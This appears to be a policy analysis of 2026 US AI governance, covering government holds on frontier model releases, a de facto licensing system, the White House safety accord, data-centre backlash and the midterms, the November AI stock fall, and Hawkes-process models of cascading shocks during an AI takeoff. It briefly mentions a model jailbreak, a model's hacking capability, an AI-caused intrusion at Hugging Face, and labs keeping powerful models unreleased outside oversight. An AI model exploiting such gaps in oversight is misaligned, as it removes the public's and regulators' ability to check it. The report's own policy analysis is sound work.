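The Trump administration was in dispute with Anthropic before Mythos existed. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business before. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) reproduces comments by Adam Thierer, a technology analyst, who thought that taking down Anthropic had become the administration's priority. The presidential adviser David Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

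Distrust over Mythos was a more specific reason. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request, but by then, before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

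Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated OpenAI's next model as the answer to whether Anthropic was a special case. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had sat next to Trump at a summit nine days earlier, called this "bad news". According to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update*, the administration agreed on 8 July to a broad launch, and the model became public the next day.

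Hostility to Anthropic cannot explain why the government also held back OpenAI's model. It may explain why OpenAI got a request before launch while Anthropic got a 90-minute ultimatum afterwards, although OpenAI had also just seen what might happen if it refused. Most likely, the models' capabilities made the government willing to intervene in releases at all, and its bad relations with Anthropic made the first intervention harsher than it needed to be. This supports the claim that AI progress makes shocks more likely, though the size of this shock depended heavily on politics.

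### Licensing in all but name

Days before the withdrawal, an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that the courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible statute behind it. The government instead relied on its power to punish companies that went ahead without its agreement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the case at length in August, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner argues there that the government now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public gets access, and that it does so in secret, which would let a president favour friendly companies. Conner accepts that the government may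 sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, subject to court review.

The government replies that participation is voluntary. A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The executive order supports this on paper, and OpenAI described its limited release as a short-term step. But when Kessler was asked in testimony what would make the next lab come forward, he answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not. A company that expects export controls if it declines has a choice only in a narrow sense, so Conner's argument is stronger.

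The government completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies know the details. Coleman reports that the framework excludes open-source models, a large part of the market that includes many of the leading Chinese models.

### Whether delays would replace shocks

A standing framework should make government action more predictable. If officials object before a release, customers don't lose a tool they already depend on. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late, a delay not much shorter than the 18 days Fable was offline, but it didn't break anyone's software.

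Early contact does not guarantee this, though. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable, according to a source close to the company, and officials had not objected. American and British government testers had also helped test its safeguards in the weeks before launch. The alarming report came from a company that tested the model after its release, when far more people could look for weaknesses. As long as new users can find what official testers missed, any release could lead to a sudden withdrawal.

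Routine delays could also take more time in total than the shocks they replace. Suppose, for illustration, that one release in ten would otherwise lead to an 18-day withdrawal. The average loss would be 1.8 days per release, compared with up to 30 days if the government used its full review period every time. Labs can train their next model during a review, so reviews mostly delay customers rather than research.

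In a fast takeoff, the same review period would keep much more progress from the public. In Gan's 18-month example, the capability index rises by about 0.01 in the first month and by 0.25 in the last. A 30-day review that made little difference at the start would leave the public a quarter of the whole takeoff behind at the end, and a government under pressure to keep up with rivals might then abandon the review.

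### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September added safety commitments to the arrangements for early access. Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Each promised internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

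The accord does not limit speed, and Gan argues that better safety could increase it. If audits led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, development would become less dangerous, so labs would race harder and raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, it would fall to about 4%. By Gan's formula, the extra research would also shorten the takeoff from 18 months to about 16, which would raise the total risk of outside shocks if the speed exponent is above 1.

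The size of this response is unrealistic because the two shares add up to 100%. That leaves no compute for customers, and labs need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. Gan's more robust point is that each lab would still be free to choose its own speed even if the accord's four layers were compulsory.

The model also leaves out what auditors might find. If an auditor found a dangerous capability and the government learned of it, officials could respond with another letter. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, but audits would give more people inside knowledge, making it harder to keep a serious problem from officials. Audits could also prevent some withdrawals by catching problems before release.

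### Reasons to reveal less

Anthropic's openness did not protect it. It had publicised Mythos's hacking skills, and an administration official told Axios that Mythos had set the threshold above which models needed government attention. Another lab might therefore describe its models more modestly or let fewer outsiders test them. If companies like Amazon then find fewer weaknesses, the government will learn about the ones they miss later, perhaps from an attack.

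So far the labs have mostly responded by sharing more with the government. Anthropic offered earlier access and faster reports, and OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch. Both still wanted to sell their models, and cooperating was the easiest way to do that.

The framework applies when a company plans to release a model to others, so it doesn't cover a model that a lab keeps for its own use. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has called undisclosed models an important loophole. Today a lab that keeps a model secret gives up the revenue from selling it. Late in a takeoff, a model might be worth more as a researcher inside the lab than as a product. A lab in that position would lose little if it didn't release the model or if sales were banned.

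## Public and labour backlash up to the 2026 US midterm elections

Public opposition has constrained AI mainly through planning decisions, because Americans could often vote on whether data centres were built, but not on what AI companies trained in them. Unlike a model, a data centre can't be kept secret. A large site can cover hundreds of hectares and use as much electricity as a city, and it usually needs a local council's permission.

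### Cancelled projects

Three trackers follow American data centre projects that ran into local opposition, but they count different things. The news outlet Heatmap counts cancellations. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) gives its early figures, and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the latest. Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, counts delays as well as cancellations. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the first-quarter total, and Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) report its other totals. Relae, a climate company, counts projects that community opposition stopped, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

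| Period | Heatmap (cancelled) | Data Center Watch (blocked or delayed) | Relae (stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 projects | – | – |
| 2024 | 6 projects | – | – |
| 2025 | 25 projects | 48 projects, $156 billion | – |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | – | 75 projects, $130 billion | – |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | – | 45 projects, $68 billion | – |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $130 billion | – | 16 projects |

Data Center Watch, Heatmap and Relae all show far more opposition than two years earlier, but they differ on the recent trend. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half in the second quarter of 2026. Heatmap found that cancellations were speeding up, with half of the year's $260 billion in cancelled investment coming between July and September. Relae's count for that quarter was more than double the seven of a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the quarter's halted investment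 at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

The sums are large next to the more than $800 billion that Heatmap expects the biggest technology companies to invest this year, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a project's value covers years of construction. Many proposals would also have failed anyway for lack of power or money. Capacity is a better measure of what AI lost. According to Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025*, the 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of four or five large nuclear reactors.

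### Pauses by towns and states

Many governments went further and declared moratoria, temporary bans on new projects. In April 2026 Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In June New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on sites that use more than 20 megawatts (North Dakota Legislature (2026)). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul instead ordered a pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026)). Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters.

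Texas matters more because companies plan to build so much there. By early August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had halted new grid connections for data centres until the state's grid operator finished an audit (McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026)). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national pause in March, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that few people expected the bill to advance.

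Towns and counties acted sooner and in greater numbers. Davis Wright Tremaine counted more than 54 local moratoria in the spring, and McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local bans or restrictions by August. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by then at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction. Some acted before receiving a proposal, including Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month pause after developers contacted its neighbours (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Independence County, Arkansas, worried about its water supply, adopted a moratorium that lasts through 2031.

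### Jobs, strikes and violence

Many people fear losing work to AI, but this fear has done less to constrain the technology. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks lay-off announcements, found that American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025, or 4.5% of the total. The true share could be higher or lower, because some executives may blame AI rather than admit they hired too many people, while others may cite a reorganisation to avoid bad publicity.

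The best-known strikes over AI took place in Hollywood in 2023, when film and television writers stopped work for 148 days and actors for 118. AI was one of several issues, alongside pay. The writers won a rule that studios can't make them use AI, and the actors won rights over digital copies of themselves. Video game performers then struck for almost a year, mainly over AI. The writers' strike began five months after ChatGPT came out because their contract expired that month. These agreements limit how one industry uses AI but don't stop labs from training better models. Construction unions have often supported data centres, which give their members work.

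A few people have threatened or used violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that it linked to a former anti-AI activist. In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, leaving a note that opposed such projects. Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The suspect had written about the danger of human extinction, so the motive was apparently opposition to AI itself rather than to a local building project. There's no sign that either attack slowed AI development. A more successful one could raise security costs or drive some researchers out of the field, but it could also discredit peaceful opponents.

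### What polls show

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the following August, and was still about 50% in mid-2025. Concern therefore stayed level through two years of rapid progress, while cancellations rose from two to 25 a year. Responses to the survey that the AI Futures Project had chosen were also flat.

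Polls about data centres are newer, and harder to compare because they asked different questions. Late in 2025 an Ipsos survey found nearly half of Americans opposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. A Gallup poll in March 2026 found 70% opposed. In August, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported 59%. These figures don't show that opposition rose and then fell. Opposition to a nearby data centre is now at least as common as concern about AI, and residents can act on it at a council meeting.

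### The elections of 3 November 2026

Democrats took control of Congress and at least five governorships from Republicans. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 12 supported bans or moratoria on data centres and 32 wanted stronger regulation, according to Data Center Watch figures in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) also report the main pledges.

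| State | Position of the winning candidate for governor |
|---|---|
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa: pause until the legislature can pass restrictions |
| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms: pause construction across the state |
| Ohio, Michigan, New Mexico | Stop or pause construction |
| Maine | Hannah Pingree: pause construction |
| Wisconsin | David Crowley: supports a moratorium, after first opposing one |
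| New York, Oregon | Prolong existing pauses |

Stock and Thornton report that about 40% of planned US data centre capacity is in states whose new governors promised to stop or pause construction. The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that the elections put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

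The winning governors promised more than they can do alone. A governor can halt permits by executive order, as Hochul did, but courts can overturn an order and a successor can cancel it, so a lasting moratorium usually needs a law. Democrats gained full control of state government in Michigan and Wisconsin, which makes a law there more likely. They did not gain it in Texas, Ohio or Georgia, the three states with the most capacity at risk, so the new governors there will probably need Republican votes to pass one.

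Opponents of data centres in Georgia gained influence over electricity regulation when Democrats won a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission. Democrats will control the commission for the first time since 1996. It can't ban data centres, but it can influence whether households or technology companies pay for the power plants that supply them.

Voters also approved 44 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres, with 77% voting in favour, according to *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), written for the advocacy group More Perfect Union. At least 17 were outright bans, according to Bloomberg Economics figures that Stock and Thornton cite. About 266,000 people voted on the measures, an average of fewer than 6,000 on each, mostly in places where opponents were already organised. The results are good evidence of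 opinion in those places, but not of national opinion.

Data centres probably did not decide who won most of the larger contests. ABC News reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, but that they weren't among the top issues for most voters. Before the vote, Data Center Watch had seen little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decided elections. Opposition to them did change candidates' positions. Crowley came to support a moratorium under pressure from a Republican opponent, and Abbott imposed his pause on grid connections before losing to Hinojosa. Some new limits would therefore have been likely even if Republicans had done better. Share prices fell sharply two days after the vote.

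### What drove the backlash

AI capability, data-centre construction and the cost of living could each explain the backlash, but they changed at different times. Capability rose quickly throughout, and the public's best-known encounter with it was ChatGPT in late 2022. Opposition surged in 2025, two years after concern about AI had levelled off, which is later than we would expect if alarm at capability had driven it. The pledges and local pauses were mostly about water, power bills and tax breaks, concerns that would apply equally to a data centre used for video streaming.

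Construction fits the timing better. The largest technology companies raised their spending by more than half in 2024 and again in 2025, and cancellations rose too. Texas, Ohio and Georgia are also centres of both construction and opposition. But cancellations tripled in 2024 and quadrupled in 2025, much faster than spending grew, so each project became more likely to be cancelled. One reason may be that opponents learned from each other's victories. According to Fortune (2026), the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, though construction can't have doubled in that time. State legislatures also open their sessions in January, which gave campaigners a reason to organise then.

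The cost of living does not explain the early backlash well. American inflation peaked in mid-2022, when almost nobody was cancelling data centres, and had fallen a long way by 2025. Household electricity prices rose about 10% in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas expensive, but only 3 to 6% a year over the next three years. In 2026, though, war with Iran pushed up oil prices and inflation (AP, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026). Voters angry about prices could blame local data centres as well as the president.

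Data centres raise some electricity prices. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. In its July 2024 auction, the price it pays for this rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the auction's $14.7 billion total cost to data centres. Households began paying the higher price in June 2025, the year cancellations quadrupled. Much of Ohio is in PJM, but Texas and Georgia have separate grids, so the auction can't explain opposition there.

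Most likely, data centre construction determined when and where the backlash began, while high prices in 2026 gave its supporters political power. AI capability mattered indirectly, because companies build data centres in the expectation that AI will improve. The risk of this kind of backlash therefore depends more on the number of sites than on how good the models are. Opposition might barely change if a software breakthrough doubled the speed of AI progress without any new buildings, and it would probably continue if AI stopped improving but construction went on.

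### Stopped or moved

A cancellation in one county may only move a data centre to the next. Developers often approach several places for one project, so a tracker can count a project as cancelled when the company has just chosen another site. Struta quotes a warning that broad moratoria can push developers to places with more predictable rules. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, which favours restrictions, agrees that developers may respond this way and uses the point to argue for a national pause. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted its moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior has no authority.

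Nobody has a good count of how many cancelled projects reappeared elsewhere, but total construction gives an upper limit on how much opposition has slowed the industry. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to open in 2027. The tally appears to cover only projects delayed by formal bans, so it leaves out the many that developers dropped after protests. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that cancellations and moratoria were real, but that construction starts were still rising sharply.

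Opposition is one of several causes of data centre delays. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, while the research firm Sightline knew of only nine cancellations. SemiAnalysis disputes the popular claim that half of the data centres due in 2026 face delay, but accepts that some do.

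Local resistance doesn't always stop a project. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met sustained opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

Moving projects to another state becomes harder as more states adopt pauses. If every new governor kept the promise to pause and developers moved half of the affected capacity, about 20% of planned American capacity would still be delayed or lost. This is a rough upper estimate for the next year or two, because legislatures and courts will block some pauses and some of the planned projects would never have opened anyway.

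### A slow brake or a sudden one

The evidence so far suggests that backlash acts slowly and locally, by obstructing permits for data centres that would not have opened for years. In Gan's model, if opposition made a lab's compute double every 12 months instead of every six from the first day, an 18-month takeoff would last about 22 and a half months. If the slowdown began in month 12, the takeoff would end only about two weeks later than it otherwise would.

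Elections also add a lag. Most of the new governors take office in January 2027, and Americans won't elect another Congress until November 2028. A takeoff that began early in 2027 and lasted 18 months would end before that vote.

Others think opposition could arrive suddenly after a warning shot, an alarming but limited incident that shows people what AI could do. Advocates of a halt to superintelligence research have proposed conditions that such an event would have to meet:

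- It happens while there's still time to act.
- It is vivid, and sudden enough that people don't get used to it by degrees.
- It goes beyond what they had expected.
- They blame AI for it.
- They want less AI development, not more AI for defence.
- A workable policy is ready, with people in a position to push it through.

Most of the usual candidates fail at least one of these tests. An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid, but scientists still argue about the origin of COVID-19, and proving that a chatbot had helped would be harder. Governments would also want AI to help find a vaccine. A military success with AI would make rival states want better AI. Cyberattacks are already familiar, and the natural response is to buy AI that finds vulnerabilities before attackers do. When an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody could immediately say whether AI had played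 a part. AI clearly caused the intrusion at Hugging Face that month, but the intrusion hurt few ordinary people, which may be why no government halted development.

The advocates themselves conclude that a successful warning shot may never come and that governments shouldn't wait for one. But the conditions may be too strict, because they describe what would persuade the public. No public harm had occurred before Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June. The withdrawal took only a few officials with authority and a reason to be afraid. A lasting limit on the whole industry would need much wider support.

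The elections did help with the last condition. Several states will soon have governors who have promised a pause, and New York's order gives them a model to copy, so a frightening incident in 2027 could lead to statewide bans within days. But those bans would only halt new construction, which does little to slow AI late in a takeoff, as with a market crash. To slow AI then, a government would have to restrict existing data centres, which the pledges don't cover.

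## The stock market fall of November 2026 and shocks that trigger shocks

On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. Over the next three weeks, Nvidia lost and regained its chief executive, the US government tightened its chip rules, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, a day before another steep fall. Shocks this close together may be triggering one another, or they may share a cause.

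### From the election to early December

| Date | Event | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Nov | Best day in three months, after the election | 7,689 |
| 5 Nov | AI shares plunge | 7,354 |
| 12 Nov | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia | – |
| 15 Nov | US publishes its rule on remote access to chips | – |
| 19 Nov | Anthropic's shares start trading | 7,176 |
| 20 Nov | AI shares plunge again | 6,910 |
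| 23 Nov | Nvidia reinstates Huang | – |
| 27 Nov | Best week in more than a year ends | 7,298 |
| 1 Dec | Recovery continues | 7,404 |
| 4 Dec | Investors react to weak OpenAI revenue | 7,297 |

Shares in companies that supply data centres fell most on 5 November. Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%, according to AP. The index then fell for seven trading days in a row, starting on the day Huang resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive.

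Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November, the largest share offering ever, and its share price rose from $83 to as much as $115 that day. On 20 November the shares closed at $88, Nvidia lost 13.8% and the S&P 500 lost 3.7%, leaving the index more than 10% below its record of 6 October. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) notes that most shares outside technology rose on 20 November. A strategist quoted in Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026) thought investors were trying to judge whether enthusiasm for AI had peaked.

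By then Nvidia's shares were worth little more than half of their October peak. President Trump called publicly for Huang's return, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, days after turning him down. The shares opened 33% higher (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The S&P 500 gained 5.6% that week, its best in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*).

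The index had regained about half of what it lost between 4 and 20 November when the recovery stalled on 4 December. OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target, and Nvidia was expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

### What reporters and analysts blamed

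Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) and the reports by AP and Lichtenberg name most of the following causes or pressures.

| Cause | Connection with AI |
|---|---|
| AI shares were too expensive and the spending might not pay off | Direct, through expectations |
| High interest rates | Slight |
| War with Iran, which raised oil prices and inflation | None |
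| Election victories for candidates who want to pause data centre construction | Through construction |
| Huang's resignation | Indirect, since AI made Nvidia's chips a security matter |
| Trump's threat to tax American firms that build data centres abroad | Through construction |
| Sales by investors who had borrowed to buy technology shares | None |

None of these is an advance in AI. Unlike in the software slump, investors doubted that AI would earn enough. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, got a muted response, and the company's revenue shortfall deepened those doubts in December.

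The war and interest rates do more to explain why markets were fragile than why shares fell when they did. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, yet AI shares lifted the market to a record in October. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.30% that month but was down to 4.84% on 5 November, so yields were falling when shares fell. Higher rates and oil prices should also hurt companies of all kinds, but on 20 November the losses were concentrated in technology. Losses were concentrated there again on 4 December, when more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

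Interest rates are not entirely independent of AI either. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in early autumn that huge bond sales by technology companies were crowding out other borrowers and helping to push up government bond yields. The war is more clearly independent of AI.

The election's role is harder to judge. Investors knew the main results on 4 November, but shares rose strongly that day and fell the next. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the governors' races meant for construction, much as they took a week to react to DeepSeek's R1. But AI shares had been rising and falling for months over borrowing costs, so a fall of some size was plausible whoever won.

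### Effects on AI financing

Companies that borrow to build data centres suffered the clearest damage. Investors measure a bond's risk by its spread, the extra yield it pays over a safe government bond. The typical spread on data centre projects' bonds widened by 1.18 percentage points over the three months to early December, according to The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026), which summarises a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds. Spreads widened by only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but by 1.78 points for Oracle, which has much more debt relative to the cash it generates.

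Much of this began before the election. In mid-October, Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that borrowing costs had surged for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. One of its bonds yielded more than 16%, and the price of insurance against default implied a 63% chance that the company would default within five years (Dong (2026), on Wallstreetcn). That is a hazard of about 1.7% a month. Such prices overstate the danger, because insurers charge extra for bearing the risk. The day before the election, Ma (2026) asked in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* whether there was enough capital to finance everyone's AI plans.

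Borrowers could still raise money in November, but they paid more. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had to offer a yield of 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt. Anthropic's offering went ahead, although its shares briefly fell below $83 the following week. Investors could offer less for shares in OpenAI, which may list in 2027.

The largest firms appear to have kept their investment plans. The credit-rating agency Moody's said on 30 November that it expected Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to invest a combined $1 trillion or more in 2027, with more of it borrowed, according to Jiemian News (2026). Smaller cloud companies look more exposed. In early December the research service Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of their spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026).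 Bloomberg Intelligence attributed the cut to infrastructure limits and worry about data centre expansion as well as tighter financing, so the fall in share prices accounts for only part of it.

The cut averages about $130 billion a year, perhaps a tenth of the industry's spending. In Gan's model, a lab with a tenth less compute from the start of an 18-month takeoff would finish about 18 days later. The real delay would probably be shorter in a takeoff that began in 2027, because Bloomberg Intelligence expects the smaller firms' spending to grow by about 40% that year and not to slow sharply until 2028.

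### Self-exciting processes

Earthquakes trigger aftershocks, some of which trigger further aftershocks. In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a general model of events that behave this way, now called a Hawkes process. It is self-exciting, meaning that each event temporarily raises the chance of another. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, the rate at which events would occur if none had happened before. The sum covers every earlier event, and tᵢ is the time of event i. Each event adds α to the rate, and this increase decays at a speed set by β.

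If the background rate is 2% a month, α is 25% a month and β is 0.5, the monthly rate of shocks jumps to 27% immediately after a shock. Three months later, if there has been no other shock, it has fallen to about 7.6%.

The branching ratio is the average number of further shocks that one shock directly causes. In this model it equals α/β, or 0.5 in the example. If the ratio is b, one shock directly causes b others on average, which cause b² more, and so on. The total, including the original shock, is

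1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

At a ratio b of 0.5, one shock leads to two in total, counting the first, and at 0.8 to five. The formula holds only if b is below 1. Above 1, each generation of shocks is larger on average than the one before, and a cascade can grow indefinitely.

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. At a ratio of 0.5, about 61% of shocks trigger nothing, while about 8% lead to clusters of five or more. At a ratio of 0.8, 45% trigger nothing and about a quarter lead to clusters of five or more. A single shock that triggers nothing is therefore weak evidence that shocks don't spread.

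Self-excitation does not change the chance of at least one shock in a takeoff that starts quietly, because only the background rate matters until the first shock. In the example, a background rate of 2% a month over 18 months makes that chance 30%, with or without aftershocks. But aftershocks raise the expected number of shocks from 0.36 to about 0.64. In takeoffs with at least one shock, the average number rises from 1.2 to about 2.1.

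AI progress could raise the background rate, the branching ratio or both. An advance that alarms a rival government raises the background rate. Financing data centres with debt raises the branching ratio, because one company's failure can then cause others.

The length of the takeoff matters too, because the branching ratio counts consequences even if they arrive after the takeoff ends. Suppose a shock hits in month 15 of an 18-month takeoff. If its consequences take six months on average, as they might in politics, only 39% will arrive before the takeoff ends. If they take two weeks, as in a market panic, nearly all will.

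### Politics and markets exciting each other

Shocks of one kind can also trigger shocks of another. Elections can unsettle markets, and a market crash can push politicians to act. A model that includes these effects is called mutually exciting, and it replaces the single branching ratio with a table of numbers. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Caused by one political shock | Caused by one market shock |
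|---|---|---|
| Political shocks | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Market shocks | 0.5 | 0.1 |

One political shock directly causes, on average, 0.2 further political shocks and 0.5 market shocks, a total of 0.7. Those cause 0.39 more, which cause another 0.24. After that, each generation is about 0.6 times the size of the one before. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1), and it serves as the branching ratio. Cascades die out because it is below 1.

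Across all generations, a political shock leads to about 2.7 shocks, including itself, and a market shock to about 2.3. If the two kinds never affected each other, the totals would be only 1.25 and 1.1, so most of the cascade comes from the links between politics and markets. Doubling both cross-links, to 0.8 and 1.0, would raise the eigenvalue to about 1.05, and cascades could then grow indefinitely. An analyst who studied each kind separately would miss this danger, because political shocks rarely cause other political shocks and market shocks rarely cause other market shocks.

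November 2026 may contain an example of each cross-link. The election may have contributed to the fall of 5 November, and the collapse in Nvidia's shares probably encouraged Trump to intervene, since he justified Huang's return partly by its importance to the American economy. But his intervention raised prices. In the standard Hawkes formula every event makes others more likely, so the formula cannot represent a response that makes further shocks less likely. Governments and central banks often step in during a crisis, and a model that leaves out such responses will tend to exaggerate how far a severe crisis spreads.

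### Fitting the models to crashes and violence

*Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes* (Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven, 2015) fitted a model of jumps, sudden price changes too large to be ordinary daily variation, to stock markets around the world. A jump in one region made further jumps more likely there and in other regions, and the American market usually influenced the others more than they influenced it. If that pattern holds for AI shares, a panic on Wall Street would be more likely to spread to Seoul than the reverse. On 5 November South Korea's main index fell 5.3% before New York had opened, but this followed earlier falls in AI shares, so the order of events on a single day is weak evidence of which market influenced the other.

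Researchers have also applied such models to violence. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) estimated that each mass killing with firearms in the United States incites at least 0.3 more, and each school shooting at least 0.22 more. The risk stayed raised for about 13 days on average. At a rate of 0.3, each mass killing that happens independently leads to a total of about 1.4, including the first.

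Lankford and Tomek (2018), however, concluded in *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* that clusters over short periods were consistent with chance. The two groups reached opposite conclusions even though both had far more events to study than anyone will have for AI shocks.

### Contagion or a common cause

Shocks can also cluster because an outside condition makes several of them likely at once. Suppose shocks never trigger one another, but the chance of one is 1% in a calm month and 20% in a tense month, and a tenth of months are tense. The average chance is then 2.9% a month. If a shock occurs, there is a 69% chance that the month is tense. If the same conditions last into the next month, the chance of another shock is about 14%, nearly five times the average. Fitting a simple Hawkes model to these shocks would give a substantial branching ratio, although the true ratio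 is zero.

George Mohler tried to separate the effects of a changing background rate from those of events triggering one another in *Modeling and Estimation of Multi-Source Clustering in Crime and Security Data* (2013). Mohler applied a model that included both to crime in Chicago and to political violence in Northern Ireland, Israel and Iraq. Separating them requires many events, because a rising background rate and a series of aftershocks look much alike over a short period.

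The shocks of November 2026 had at least two possible common causes. One is tight credit, which was already hurting CoreWeave in October. The other is the AI boom, which fed the campaigns against data centres, the borrowing that made investors nervous and the Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips. The political, financial and chip shocks could therefore all have come from the boom without any of them triggering another, and they would still be partly endogenous.

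The timing of several events is evidence for a common cause. The law fixes the date of the midterm elections, Anthropic had been preparing to go public since at least June, and officials had been working towards a rule on remote access long before Huang resigned. The fall of 5 November cannot have caused any of these, although it may have affected how investors reacted to them.

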